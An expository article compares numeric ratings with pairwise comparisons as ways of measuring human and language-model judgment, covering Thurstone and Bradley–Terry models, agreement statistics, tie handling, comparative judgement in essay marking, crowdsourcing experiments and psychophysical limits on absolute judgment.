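# Ratings and Pairwise Comparisons: How Reliable and Consistent Each Is as a Measure of Human and Model Judgment

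## Two ways to ask for a judgment

Rating and pairwise comparison are the two standard ways to turn an opinion about quality into data. A rating is a judge's score for one item on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5, and a comparison is a judge's choice of the better of two items. Food companies use these judgments to choose between recipes, schools use them to grade essays, and AI developers use them to decide which of a chatbot's answers it should learn from. The judge is usually a person, though language models now do a good deal of this work. Either format can put a set of items in order, and researchers have run experiments for almost a century on whether the two are interchangeable.

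The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes two chatbots' responses to the same request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem uses regular rhymed couplets. The other has looser rhymes and a joke about the fish's three-second memory. There is no answer key for which poem is better, so someone has to judge. In a rating study, a judge reads each poem separately and scores it from 1 to 7. In a comparison study, the judge sees both poems side by side and picks one.

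Suppose the couplets get a 5 and the other poem a 4. The judge apparently prefers the couplets, though the judge was not asked to choose between them. This is a rating-derived preference, meaning one inferred by comparing the separate ratings of two items. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same chatbot answers and converted the ratings into preferences this way. Two 5s make a tie, but the judge may still see a difference worth less than a full point. A comparison can produce a tie only if the form has an "equal" option, which theirs had but many lack.

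With several judges, the researcher averages each poem's ratings and sorts the poems by average. Unlike a choice between two poems, ratings also show how far apart they were judged to be. Scores of 7 and 1 give the same winner as scores of 5 and 4, but the gap is much larger.

### From choices to scores

Getting scores from comparisons takes more work, since a single choice shows only that A beat B. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to derive scores from judges' inconsistency. A judge's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next, so the worse of two items will sometimes win if they are close in quality, but almost never if they are far apart. The proportion of wins therefore measures the distance between them.

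In the simplest version, which Thurstone labelled Case V, the impressions of A and B vary independently around their scores s_A and s_B, each following a normal curve with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two impressions then has standard deviation σ√2, and

P(A beats B) = Φ( (s_A − s_B) / (σ√2) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Researchers run the formula backwards: 64 wins in 100 put A about half a σ above B. The general law gives each item its own spread and lets the two impressions move together, with correlation r, so that √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B) replaces σ√2. Thurstone had a reason for including r. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens at once, which pushes r up. Contrast, where a fine specimen makes its neighbour look poor, pushes it down.

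The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a close relative in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model each item has a positive "worth" π, and

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), with s = log π.

The curve is logistic, whereas Thurstone's is normal. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits Ernst Zermelo with the same formula for chess players in 1929, and reports that the logistic and normal versions give very similar results in practice. His worked example is a taste test of four versions of one product. Version 2 beat version 1 in 112 of 140 tastings, and fitting the model to all the tested pairs gives versions 1 to 4 worths of 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. Nobody compared version 3 with version 4, but the model can still give version 3 a 62% chance of beating version 4 because tasters compared both with versions 1 and 2. The calculation fails unless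 a chain of comparisons connects all the items.

Comparisons can rank one goldfish poem above another and measure the gap relative to how much the judges' own judgments vary, but no number of comparisons can show whether either poem is good. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score s leaves them unchanged.

### Offsets and errors

Ratings have a different weakness: one person's 5 is another person's 3. A simple model makes the trouble precise. When a rater scores an item,

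rating = quality of the item + offset of the rater + momentary error

The offset is a personal constant, positive for a lenient rater and negative for a strict one. The error is a fresh draw every time. (The model ignores the rounding of scores to whole numbers.)

When one rater scores both A and B, the rater's offset cancels in the difference between the scores, leaving the quality gap plus the difference between the two errors. When different raters score A and B, the difference between their offsets also remains. For example, suppose A is better by 0.5, and offsets and errors each have a standard deviation of 1. With one rater, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41, and A gets the higher score with probability Φ(0.5/1.41), or 64%. With two raters, there are four sources of noise, so the standard deviation is 2 and the probability is Φ(0.5/2), or 60%.

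The difference of four percentage points doubles the number of ratings needed. For a 95% chance that A's average beats B's, 22 raters are enough if each scores both items, which makes 44 ratings. If separate groups score A and B, each group needs 44 people, which makes 88 ratings. If the spread of the offsets doubles, each separate group needs 109 people, while 22 raters who score both items are still enough.

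The one-rater formula is Thurstone's Case V with σ equal to 1, so in this model a side-by-side choice has no advantage over two ratings from the same person. The better item wins 64% of the time either way. Comparisons avoid the problem of strict and lenient raters because the same judge sees both items, which is also true when one judge rates both. If a choice does better than one judge's two scores, there must be another reason. The judge's error may be smaller when the items are side by side, the judge's offset may change from one rating to the next, or whole-number scores may turn small differences into ties.

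In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models scored 977 Brazilian student essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The models' offsets had a standard deviation of about 64 points, and everything the simple model counts as error had a standard deviation of about 73, so treating the two spreads as equal is a fair approximation for that panel. On four sets of English essays, the average scores of two trained human raters differed by at most 1% of the range, while those of the most lenient and most severe models differed by 15 to 33%. With human raters whose averages are that close, it would hardly matter who scored which essay.

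Sunkavalli's figures also separate the error into one judge's lasting disagreement with the others about a particular essay (about 59 points) and variation when the same judge scores the same essay again (about 43 points). Repeated scoring by one judge averages out only the second part.

The difference between two reviewers' scales need not be constant. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, allow each reviewer's scale to be distorted in any way, as long as better items still get higher scores. One reviewer's 0.2 might correspond to a colleague's 0.1, and the same reviewer's 0.3 to the colleague's 0.9. Subtracting a constant can't correct this distortion, but it leaves the order of items within each reviewer's scores unchanged. Many researchers had concluded that only this order is worth keeping.

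Wang and Shah proved them wrong using a case with two items and two reviewers, each randomly assigned one item. Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.7, and the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. The lenient reviewer's item always scores higher, so choosing the item with the higher score is right only half the time. But the gap between the scores is 0.8 when the lenient reviewer gets the better item and 0.4 when the strict one does. A rule can therefore do better than chance by choosing the higher-scoring item more often when the gap is larger. One rule they suggest picks the better item 54% of the time in this example, and they prove that such a rule beats chance however the reviewers' scales are distorted. The gain is small, and they intend the result for careful work such as peer review. They note that hurried crowd workers may give scores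 that contradict their own rankings.

### Agreement, stability, sensitivity and validity

Much confusion about the two formats comes from using "reliable" to mean different things. Inter-rater agreement is how closely different judges' answers match on the same item or pair. Researchers usually report it as a coefficient that corrects for matches due to chance. Intra-rater agreement is how closely one judge's answers match when the same question is asked again. Sensitivity is the ability to detect a real difference with a given number of judgments. Validity is whether the answers measure what the researcher set out to measure.

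Judgments can have some of these properties without the others. A strict judge who always gives a poem 3 and a lenient one who always gives it 5 are both perfectly stable but never agree. Judges who give every poem a 4 are stable and agree fully, but their scores are useless for telling poems apart. Low agreement doesn't always mean low sensitivity either. In the worked example, two judges who each favour the better item 64% of the time agree with each other only 54% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Yet averaging 22 such judges puts the better item on top 95% of the time.

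Validity is the hardest to check, because a judge can be consistent about the wrong thing. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator reads as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. An annotator who always reads it as informative may pass every test of stability while measuring something the researcher didn't ask about. Repeating the question will not expose the mistake, and switching between ratings and comparisons may not either. For example, a judge who is asked which poems are original but likes tight rhymes can favour the couplets in both formats.

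Sunkavalli's essay scores also show that repeatable scores can be inaccurate. One or two scorings were enough to make every model's scores highly repeatable. But measured against a trained human rater, even the best model was less accurate than a second trained human on three of the four English essay sets, and averaging more repeats makes a biased score steadier without removing the bias. The usual check, correlation with human scores, would have missed much of this because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation. On the Brazilian essays, all twelve models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, so they looked about equally good, but their average scores were up to 219 points apart.

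### Why the format matters, and the claim to test

A reward model is trained on human or AI judgments to predict how good an answer is. It takes a request and an answer and returns a number, which developers use to train a chatbot or to pick the best of several candidate answers. Developers use the model in place of the judges, so if the format in which the judges answered affected their judgments, that effect can pass into the chatbot.

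Both formats are in use. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a paper on combining them, describes a dataset of more than 160,000 compared pairs from the AI company Anthropic, and another dataset, Open Assistant, that has five-point ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and humor.

Training on comparisons usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to sparser data than Thurstone would have wanted. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to generalise from similar answers. The standard assumption, spelled out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), is that there is a fixed probability of preferring one answer to the other and that disagreement is noise around it.

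Sun and his co-authors also argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order. If so, it matters a great deal whether ratings and comparisons yield the same order. In Bansal and colleagues' data, people's ratings and choices disagreed on 58% of pairs, counting as a disagreement every case where one format gave a tie and the other a winner.

The common view is that comparisons are easier and more reliable than ratings. The usual reasons, given in *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), are that relative judgments take less mental effort and vary less, partly because the judge doesn't have to remember an absolute scale, which can drift. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) cites similar findings, but adds that a comparison contains less information than a rating.

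Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this view directly in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people per task. They randomly assigned each person to give numbers or choose between pairs, then converted the numbers into choices. Direct choices had the lower error rate in all seven tasks, and people finished them faster. A constant offset in a person's numbers cannot explain the lower error rate, because both numbers in a converted pair came from the same person. For the areas of circles, the error rate was 6% for direct choices and 18% for converted numbers. For advertising taglines, which are more like the goldfish poems, it was 29% and 31%. Taglines have no right answer, so "error" there meant disagreement between people.

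A faster method is not necessarily easier to use. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, people finished a page of comparisons about six seconds sooner than a page of ratings but showed no clear preference for comparing.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the error in estimated scores shrinks at the same rate for ratings and pairwise comparisons as judgments accumulate, apart from constant factors. A choice yields at most one bit of information and a rating can yield more, but that difference does not grow with the number of judgments or items. Which format is better therefore depends on how noisy a single choice and a single score are for the material being judged, and only experiments can measure that.

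## How agreement is measured across scales, choices and ties

To find out which format is noisier, researchers need a figure for how well judges agree, and different figures can lead to opposite conclusions from the same answers. Suppose two judges, Ruth and Omar, each score six goldfish poems from 1 to 5:

| Poem | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
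| Omar | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which both judges give the same answer. Ruth and Omar match only on poem B, so theirs is 1 in 6, or 17%.

Cohen's kappa allows for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Ruth gives a 4 to one poem in six and Omar to two in six. If they assigned their usual scores at random, both would give a given poem a 4 with probability 1/6 × 2/6. Adding the same product for the other scores gives a chance agreement of 6/36, or 17%, which equals their observed agreement. Kappa is therefore 0, the value for judges who agree no more often than chance. Yet Ruth and Omar plainly have similar tastes, since both put A and B above the rest and their scores never differ by more than a point.

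Kappa penalizes a one-point disagreement as much as a four-point one. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more, usually in proportion to the squared difference between the scores. The squared differences between Ruth's and Omar's scores average 0.83. If Omar's scores were shuffled at random among the poems, the expected average would be 3.17. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.83/3.17, or 0.74.

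Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement, but it works for any number of judges and when scores are missing. Expected disagreement is the average disagreement across all pairs of the twelve pooled scores. For the six poems, alpha is 0.75 when disagreement is measured by squared differences and 0, like kappa, when only exact matches count as agreement.

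The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. For two judges, one version is

ICC = (MS_items − MS_error) / (MS_items + MS_error)

where MS_items measures the variation between the poems' average scores (3.15 here) and MS_error measures what is left after allowing for each poem's average and each judge's average (0.35). The result is 0.80. This "consistency" version ignores the fact that Omar's scores average half a point lower than Ruth's. An "absolute agreement" version counts that offset as disagreement and gives 0.77. Since a comparison cancels a judge's offset anyway, the consistency version is the fairer one to set beside it.

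Kendall's W converts each judge's scores to ranks, so it uses only their order. It is the spread of the poems' rank totals divided by the spread that perfect agreement would produce. Adjusted for tied ranks, W is 0.91, which indicates less agreement than it seems to, because two judges with unrelated tastes would average 0.5.

Split-half reliability is the correlation between item scores from two random halves of the judgments. With two judges, each half is one person's judgments, so the correlation of 0.81 is the reliability of a single judge's scores. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), where r is that correlation, estimates the reliability of the two judges' combined scores as 0.89.

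A panel's average score can be far more reliable than a single judge's score. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) analysed the scores that about 80 trained raters gave to 140 English speeches, nearly all by learners. For fluency, the average correlation between two raters was 0.39 and the reliability of a single rater was 0.37, but the reliability of the 80-rater average was 0.98. A paper could truthfully report any of these figures, so comparing one format's single-judge figure with the other's panel figure would not show which format is more reliable.

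### The same scores as wins and ties

The six poems make 15 pairs, and each judge's scores imply a winner or a tie in every one. Ruth and Omar favour the same poem in 10 pairs and both tie C with D. In three pairs Omar has a tie where Ruth has a winner. Only E and F get opposite winners. How well the judges agree now depends on the treatment of ties:

| Treatment of ties | Matches | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
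| Strict: a tie matches only another tie | 11 of 15 | 73% |
| Half credit: a tie against a winner counts as half a match | 12.5 of 15 | 83% |
| Soft: only opposite winners count as disagreement | 14 of 15 | 93% |
| Dropped: leave out any pair that either judge tied | 10 of 11 | 91% |
| Forced choice: no ties allowed, coin flips settle them | 12 of 15 on average | 80% |

So the same two people, with the same opinions of the poems, agree 17% of the time on a five-point scale, 73% on three outcomes and about 80% on forced choices. Real judges who have to choose between poems they scored equally may agree more or less often than coin flips would, since equal scores can hide a slight preference. The strict count, which is the harshest, produced the 58% disagreement between ratings and choices that Bansal and colleagues found.

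Correcting for chance narrows the gaps between some of these figures. In forced choices, chance agreement is 50%, so 80% agreement becomes a kappa of 0.60. With three outcomes, chance agreement depends on how often each judge prefers the first poem in a pair, so the same judgments can give different kappas depending on how the researcher lists the pairs. If the researcher lists each pair alphabetically, the first poem nearly always wins, because alphabetical order follows Ruth's order of preference. Chance agreement is then 64% and kappa is only 0.26. If the researcher counts every pair in both orders, chance agreement falls to 36% and kappa rises to 0.58.

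### Which pairs the judges see

Agreement on comparisons also depends on which pairs the researcher picks. Ruth and Omar agree on all eight pairs that compare A or B with one of the other four poems, but their strict agreement on the other seven pairs is 43%.

A simple formula shows how strong this effect is. If each judge picks the better item with probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

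P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

This is 0.82 at p = 0.9 and 0.52 at p = 0.6, with corresponding kappas of 0.64 and 0.04. A researcher could give the same pool of equally careful judges easy pairs in one study and close pairs in another, and report good agreement in the first and almost none beyond chance in the second.

Agreement between ratings also depends on how much the items differ in quality. If the judges' error has a variance of 1 and the items' quality has a variance of 4, the intraclass correlation is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. If the items were nearly equal in quality, with a variance of 0.25, the same judges would have a correlation of 0.20. An agreement figure for ratings of one set of chatbot answers is therefore weak evidence of whether comparisons of a different set would have been better.

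### Ties when the true answer may be a tie

Researchers who test automatic measures of translation quality have argued longest over ties. They check whether each measure orders pairs of translations as human experts do, usually with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by a total. The variants of τ differ mainly in how they treat ties. Take Ruth as the expert and Omar as the measure. A variant that drops ties gives (10 − 1)/11, or 0.82. Including Omar's three extra ties in the total gives 9/14, or 0.64, and also counting them as pairs in opposite orders gives 6/14, or 0.43. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports that the main annual contest for these measures has used all three variants at different times, plus a fourth.

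None of these variants gives credit for a tie that both sides share. Deutsch and his co-authors illustrate this with six translations that humans scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One measure gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which is wrong about a single pair. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which is wrong about the six pairs that the humans tied. The three variants give the second measure a perfect 1.0 and the first 0.78. They propose using plain pairwise accuracy instead, the strict count in the table, which gives the first measure 93% and the second 60%.

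Strict counting is also unfair, because a measure that scores to many decimal places almost never produces a tie. In the English–German data, human experts gave equal scores to 53% of pairs, mostly because both translations were free of errors. COMET-22, a trained measure with decimal scores, tied 1.3% of pairs, while GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts the language model GPT-4 for a score, tied 70%.

Their remedy, tie calibration, treats two scores as tied when they differ by less than a threshold ε. It tries every score gap in the data as ε and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. In the six-translation example, treating scores one point apart as ties corrects three of the second measure's errors but makes two correct pairs wrong. This raises accuracy from 9 in 15 to 10 in 15, and no wider threshold gives a higher accuracy.

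The rankings depended on the statistic. Among 18 entries, including a dummy that called everything a tie, GEMBA-GPT-4 came first under one τ, fifteenth under another and sixth under calibrated accuracy. Calibrated accuracy still needs to be read against a baseline, since the dummy scored 53.4% and the best real measure only 60.5%. The threshold for calling a tie, ε, also has to be set from the test data and may not suit other data. For Chinese–English translations, the best ε for 2021 did not suit 2022, perhaps because the share of tied pairs had risen from 23% to 41%. Ties defined by a threshold are also not transitive. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, the threshold may tie 1 with 2 and 2 with 3 but still rank 3 above 1.

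Averages of five people's scores, like COMET-22's decimal scores, are rarely exactly equal. A researcher who checks averaged ratings against pairwise comparisons that had an "equal" button therefore needs a threshold for calling two averages equal.

### Scale separation reliability and the marking of essays

Schools and exam boards have produced much of the evidence on how reliable comparisons are. In comparative judgement, as they call it, teachers or examiners see two students' essays and pick the better one, and software fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the choices. Each essay gets a score and a standard error, the likely size of the error in that score. The usual summary is scale separation reliability (SSR):

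SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD² is the variance of the estimated scores, and MSE is the average of the squared standard errors. If the scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the standard errors are about 0.8, SSR is (4 − 0.64)/4, or 0.84. An SSR of 0.84 suggests that 84% of the variance in the scores reflects real differences between essays and the rest is noise.

Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019) analysed 49 comparative judgement assessments in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*. A reliability of 0.70 required 10 to 14 comparisons per essay, and 0.90 required 26 to 37. Each comparison involves two essays, so 100 essays would require 500 to 700 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90.

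Scale separation reliability (SSR) is calculated from the statistical model's error estimates, whereas split-half reliability measures how closely the scores from two groups of judges agree. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) recalculated both for 101 sets of comparisons, about three quarters of them from education. The median SSR was 0.91 and the median split-half reliability was 0.79. Part of the gap arises because each half contains only half the judges, and correcting for this with the Spearman–Brown formula raises 0.79 to 0.88. But in one set with nine novice judges, SSR was 0.76 and split-half reliability was 0.26. Kinnear, Jones and Davies recommend aiming for an SSR of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. In 32 of the 35 cases where SSR computed from half the judges was above 0.8, the two halves' scores correlated above 0.7.

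More comparisons don't always make the results reliable. In three datasets, members of the public compared coffees, ice creams or pizzas, and the scale separation reliability (SSR) was below 0.8 even with more than 100 comparisons per item. Kinnear and his co-authors suggest this is because people like different foods.

Some exam researchers tried to save effort by having software choose each pair based on the results so far, so that judges mostly compared essays of similar standard. The reported reliabilities were very high. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays and 23 judges. But in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing inflates SSR, which can exceed 0.8 even when the choices are random.

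The likely reason is that adaptive pairing reinforces early luck. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by chance moves up, and the software then pairs it mainly with other early winners. It seldom meets the weaker essays that might have shown it was ranked too high. The estimated scores spread out, and the SSR formula counts the spread as real differences. Real data fit this explanation. Among the sets with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, Kinnear and colleagues found an average SSR of 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without it. A high SSR from adaptive pairing is therefore poor evidence that comparisons beat ratings, and the geography essays' SSR of 0.97 may be due more to the software than to the essays themselves.

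### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair comparison of the two formats requires the same items, because both kinds of agreement are higher when the items vary more in quality. Even scores from one dataset can cover different items. In the English–German contest, the measure MaTESe had a τ of 0.281 and its rival Metric-X had 0.270. This version of τ is undefined when a measure ties every translation of a sentence, so MaTESe's figure covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. Deutsch and colleagues found that Metric-X scored higher, with 0.296, on the 773 sentences covered by both.

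The same people should judge by both methods, or one group should be split at random between them. Exam research often uses the same work for both methods without meeting this condition. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* draws on 150 English essays that examiners had both compared in pairs and marked with a conventional mark scheme, but separate sets of examiners did the two comparative exercises. If one set happened to be more experienced, its method would look better.

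The number of judgments also matters, as the title of that article suggests. In ordinary marking, one examiner may read each essay once, whereas up to 20 examiners read an essay that is compared 20 times. Some of the reliability of comparative judgement therefore comes from averaging many judgments, as with the 80 raters of spoken English, and ratings would gain from the same averaging. But a comparison requires reading two essays and a rating only one, so a test with equal numbers of judgments involves twice as much reading for comparisons. Giving both methods equal time would match their effort better, and a careful study reports results for both equal judgments and equal time.

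Finally, both formats need the same set of possible answers, because five levels give more chances to disagree than two, as Ruth and Omar show. The usual solution is to convert ratings into winners and ties, then apply one tie rule to both formats. This conversion discards the size of each gap. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, had 39 people answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale, then collapsed those answers to five levels and to two. The task was to predict a whole group's answers from a few people's. With two levels, a trained model did little better than simple averaging. With five, it needed about 44% fewer people to match averaging, and with 11, about 54% fewer. A test on converted ratings alone therefore shows which format gives cleaner preferences, but it can understate how useful ratings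 are to someone who uses the numbers.

Few experiments meet all these conditions, but a matched study of Chinese paintings and Dsouza and Kovatchev's student annotation study, both described later, are directly relevant to them.

### Shah and colleagues' experiments, re-examined

The seven crowdsourcing tasks in Shah and colleagues' 2014 paper meet several of the conditions, including random assignment and a common outcome space. When a worker's ratings tied, the researchers counted half an error, which is the average error from breaking the tie with a coin flip.

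A year later the result was a little weaker. In their 2015 paper, Shah and colleagues printed revised error rates:

| Task | Direct choices | Ratings converted to choices |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
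| Advertising taglines | 44% | 42% |

In the 2014 version, the error for converted distances was 46%, and direct choices had a slight advantage for taglines, the task most like judging poems or chatbot answers. That advantage has disappeared, so direct choices now do better on six tasks instead of seven. Their advantage is large for circles and piano notes, where people judge a simple sensation, and small for the other four.

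Choosers finished faster than raters, but they also gave fewer answers. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020), a later reanalysis, lists a total of 500 direct choices and choices converted from ratings for the taglines. With 100 workers, that is five each, from ten taglines. The choosers therefore took a median of 251 seconds to make five choices, about 50 seconds per choice, while the raters took 342 seconds to give ten scores, about 34 seconds per score. For search results, the figures are about 10 seconds per choice and 9 per score. Choosing took less time per item but more time per answer.

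Shah and his co-authors also worked out when comparisons beat ratings overall. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in one comparison and σ_c² the variance of the noise in one rating. With n ratings spread evenly over d items, the average squared error in an item's estimated score is σ_c²d/n. With n comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, it lies between b_ℓσ²d/n and b_uσ²d/n, where b_ℓ and b_u depend on the noise and on how far apart the items can be. The break-even condition follows:

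comparisons are better if b_uσ² < σ_c², and ratings are better if b_ℓσ² > σ_c²

Neither n nor d appears, because both errors shrink at the same rate. The theorem's weakness is that its two bounds are far apart. With the constants in the 2014 paper, it guarantees lower error for comparisons only if a rating's noise variance is at least 80 times a comparison's, and lower error for ratings only if a rating's noise variance is less than one five-thousandth of a comparison's. Almost every real case falls in between, and the paper leaves the exact boundary to future work.

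Textbook statistics can locate the boundary in one useful case, where there are many items of similar quality and plenty of judgments. If judges could report the exact difference they perceive between two items, the error per item would be σ²d/2n. A choice reveals only which item seemed better, which multiplies the error by π/2 when the items are close. Comparisons then break even with ratings at

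σ² = (4/π)σ_c² ≈ 1.27σ_c²

Suppose a judge chooses by forming two impressions, each as noisy as a rating, and picking the higher. The noise in the difference has variance 2σ_c², so ratings do better. Comparisons do better only if seeing the items side by side cuts that variance by more than a third. This calculation leaves out differences between strict and lenient raters, which can give comparisons the advantage unless every rater scores every item.

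The researchers compared these overall errors experimentally on three tasks with known answers. They repeatedly drew five choosers and five raters at random and estimated the true values from each group. Choices gave a smaller squared error than ratings for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), but ratings gave a slightly smaller error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358). Choices gave a better order in all three tasks, with a Kendall's τ of 0.55 against 0.09 for distances, 0.51 against 0.30 for notes and 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling.

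The result for distances is suspect. A τ of 0.09 means that five people's averaged estimates put the distances in nearly random order. That fits the 46% error in the 2014 version but is hard to reconcile with the 20% in the later paper, which revised the error rate but kept the same τ. Both of the later paper's figures could be right, since a few wild guesses can distort an average.

The paper recommends running a small pilot in both formats on items with known answers, measuring the noise, and then choosing a format. This works for circles and piano notes. Poems have no known answers, so a pilot can measure only how much people agree, which raises the difficulties shown by Ruth and Omar's six poems.

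## Absolute and relative judgments of tones, lengths and weights

In Shah and colleagues' tasks, pairwise comparisons outperformed ratings most clearly when people judged something simple, such as the size of a circle. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied this difference with simple stimuli such as tones, lines, colours and salty water.

The main tool for studying absolute judgments is the absolute identification experiment. The researcher numbers a set of tones from lowest to highest, say 1 to 10, and explains the numbering to the listener. On each of hundreds of trials, the listener hears one tone picked at random, names its number and then sees the correct answer. This is close to rating, since the listener judges one item at a time on a fixed scale, except that every tone has a correct score. In a discrimination experiment, the listener makes a comparison, such as hearing two tones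 and saying which is higher, or lifting two weights and saying which is heavier. A listener who can easily tell each of ten tones from its neighbours will still misname many of them when they are played one at a time.

### About seven categories

Researchers score these experiments by the information that passes from stimulus to response, in bits:

T = H(R) − H(R | S)

H(R) is the uncertainty about the listener's response R when the stimulus S is unknown, and H(R | S) is the uncertainty about R when S is known. Perfect identification of two equally likely tones gives a score of 1 bit, four tones 2 bits and eight tones 3 bits, so a score of T bits is equivalent to identifying 2^T equally likely tones perfectly.

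Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, collected the early results. In one experiment, Irwin Pollack used between 2 and 14 tones, spread from 100 to 8,000 hertz. Listeners never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four. With five or more they made frequent mistakes, and adding tones stopped adding information at about 2.5 bits, or six tones. Other senses gave similar limits:

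| Judgment | Limit in bits | Perfectly identified categories |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness of water | 1.9 | about 4 |
| Loudness of a tone | 2.3 | about 5 |
| Pitch of a tone | 2.5 | about 6 |
| Length of a line | 2.6 to 3.0 | 6 to 8 |
| Position of a pointer between two marks | 3.25 | about 10 |

Across all the stimuli, people transmitted an average of 2.6 bits, enough to distinguish about 6.5 categories. Miller observed that psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales because they suspected that finer scales would add little, and that Pollack's results with tones supported this. A longer scale does no harm, though. In the pointer experiment, people transmitted the same amount of information whether they could answer with any number from 0 to 100 or only with the positions the pointer could take.

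Spacing the tones further apart barely raises the limit. Pollack changed the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20, and the information transmitted changed by only a small percentage. A listener who can identify five high tones in one session and five low tones in another cannot identify all ten together. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews half a century of such results. Wider spacing improves identification mainly when neighbouring tones are hard to tell apart.

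The earlier model of ratings can't produce this result because its error has a fixed size, so doubling the gaps between items would make the scores much more accurate. The error has to grow with the range of the set. In an experiment with three tones, for example, listeners confused the 60 and 62 decibel tones more often when the softest tone was 54 decibels than when it was 58. If ratings of poems work the same way, adding a very bad poem to the set could make two good ones harder to separate by their scores. A direct choice between the two good poems doesn't involve the third.

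### What a score loses

In *The Dynamics of Scaling*, Petrov and Anderson (2005) showed 24 students pairs of dots on a screen and asked them to rate the distance between the dots from 1 to 9. The students saw the correct number after each answer. The shortest distance was 275 pixels and each step added 50. The students were right 54% of the time and within one step 94% of the time. Their answers carried an average of 1.68 bits of information about the distance, equivalent to identifying about three distances perfectly.

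When one student answer is drawn at random for each of the fifth and sixth distances, 475 and 525 pixels, the longer distance gets the higher number 64% of the time, the two tie 26% of the time, and the shorter one gets the higher number 10% of the time. If coin flips settle the ties, the converted scores are wrong 23% of the time.

In the earlier experiments that Petrov and Anderson used to set up their model, people who compared similar distances directly were right 75% of the time when the distances differed by 4%. These two distances differ by about 10%, so if the noise follows a normal curve, as Thurstone assumed, direct choices between them should be wrong about 5% of the time. The estimate is rough, because it mixes answers from different students and takes the two formats from different experiments, but it is close to Shah and colleagues' 17% and 6% for circles. Ties cause more than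 half of the errors in the converted scores, so a finer scale might prevent some of them. The reversals alone are about twice as common as the errors expected from direct choices.

### The pull of the previous item

Errors in absolute identification depend on the preceding items. In Petrov and Anderson's experiment, students gave a number one step too high on 10 to 15% of trials when the previous distance had been shorter than the current one, and on about 35% when it had been longer. Psychologists call this pull towards the previous item "assimilation". Items further back have a weaker, opposite effect, called "contrast". Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment that had looked for sequential effects without finding strong ones.

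Stewart, Brown and Chater (2002), in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, also found strong sequence effects when people sorted stimuli into two categories, so a two-point scale doesn't remove the problem.

The previous item and the previous response usually go together, so it is hard to tell which one the next response moves towards. Lawrence Ward and Gregory Lockhead separated them in 1971 by showing lines so dimly and briefly that people often misjudged them. Responses moved towards the previous line, not towards the number people had given it, but these people saw the correct answer after every trial. Without feedback, the previous response has the larger effect, and responses also move towards items further back. Raters of poems or chatbot answers normally get no feedback, so this second pattern is more relevant to them.

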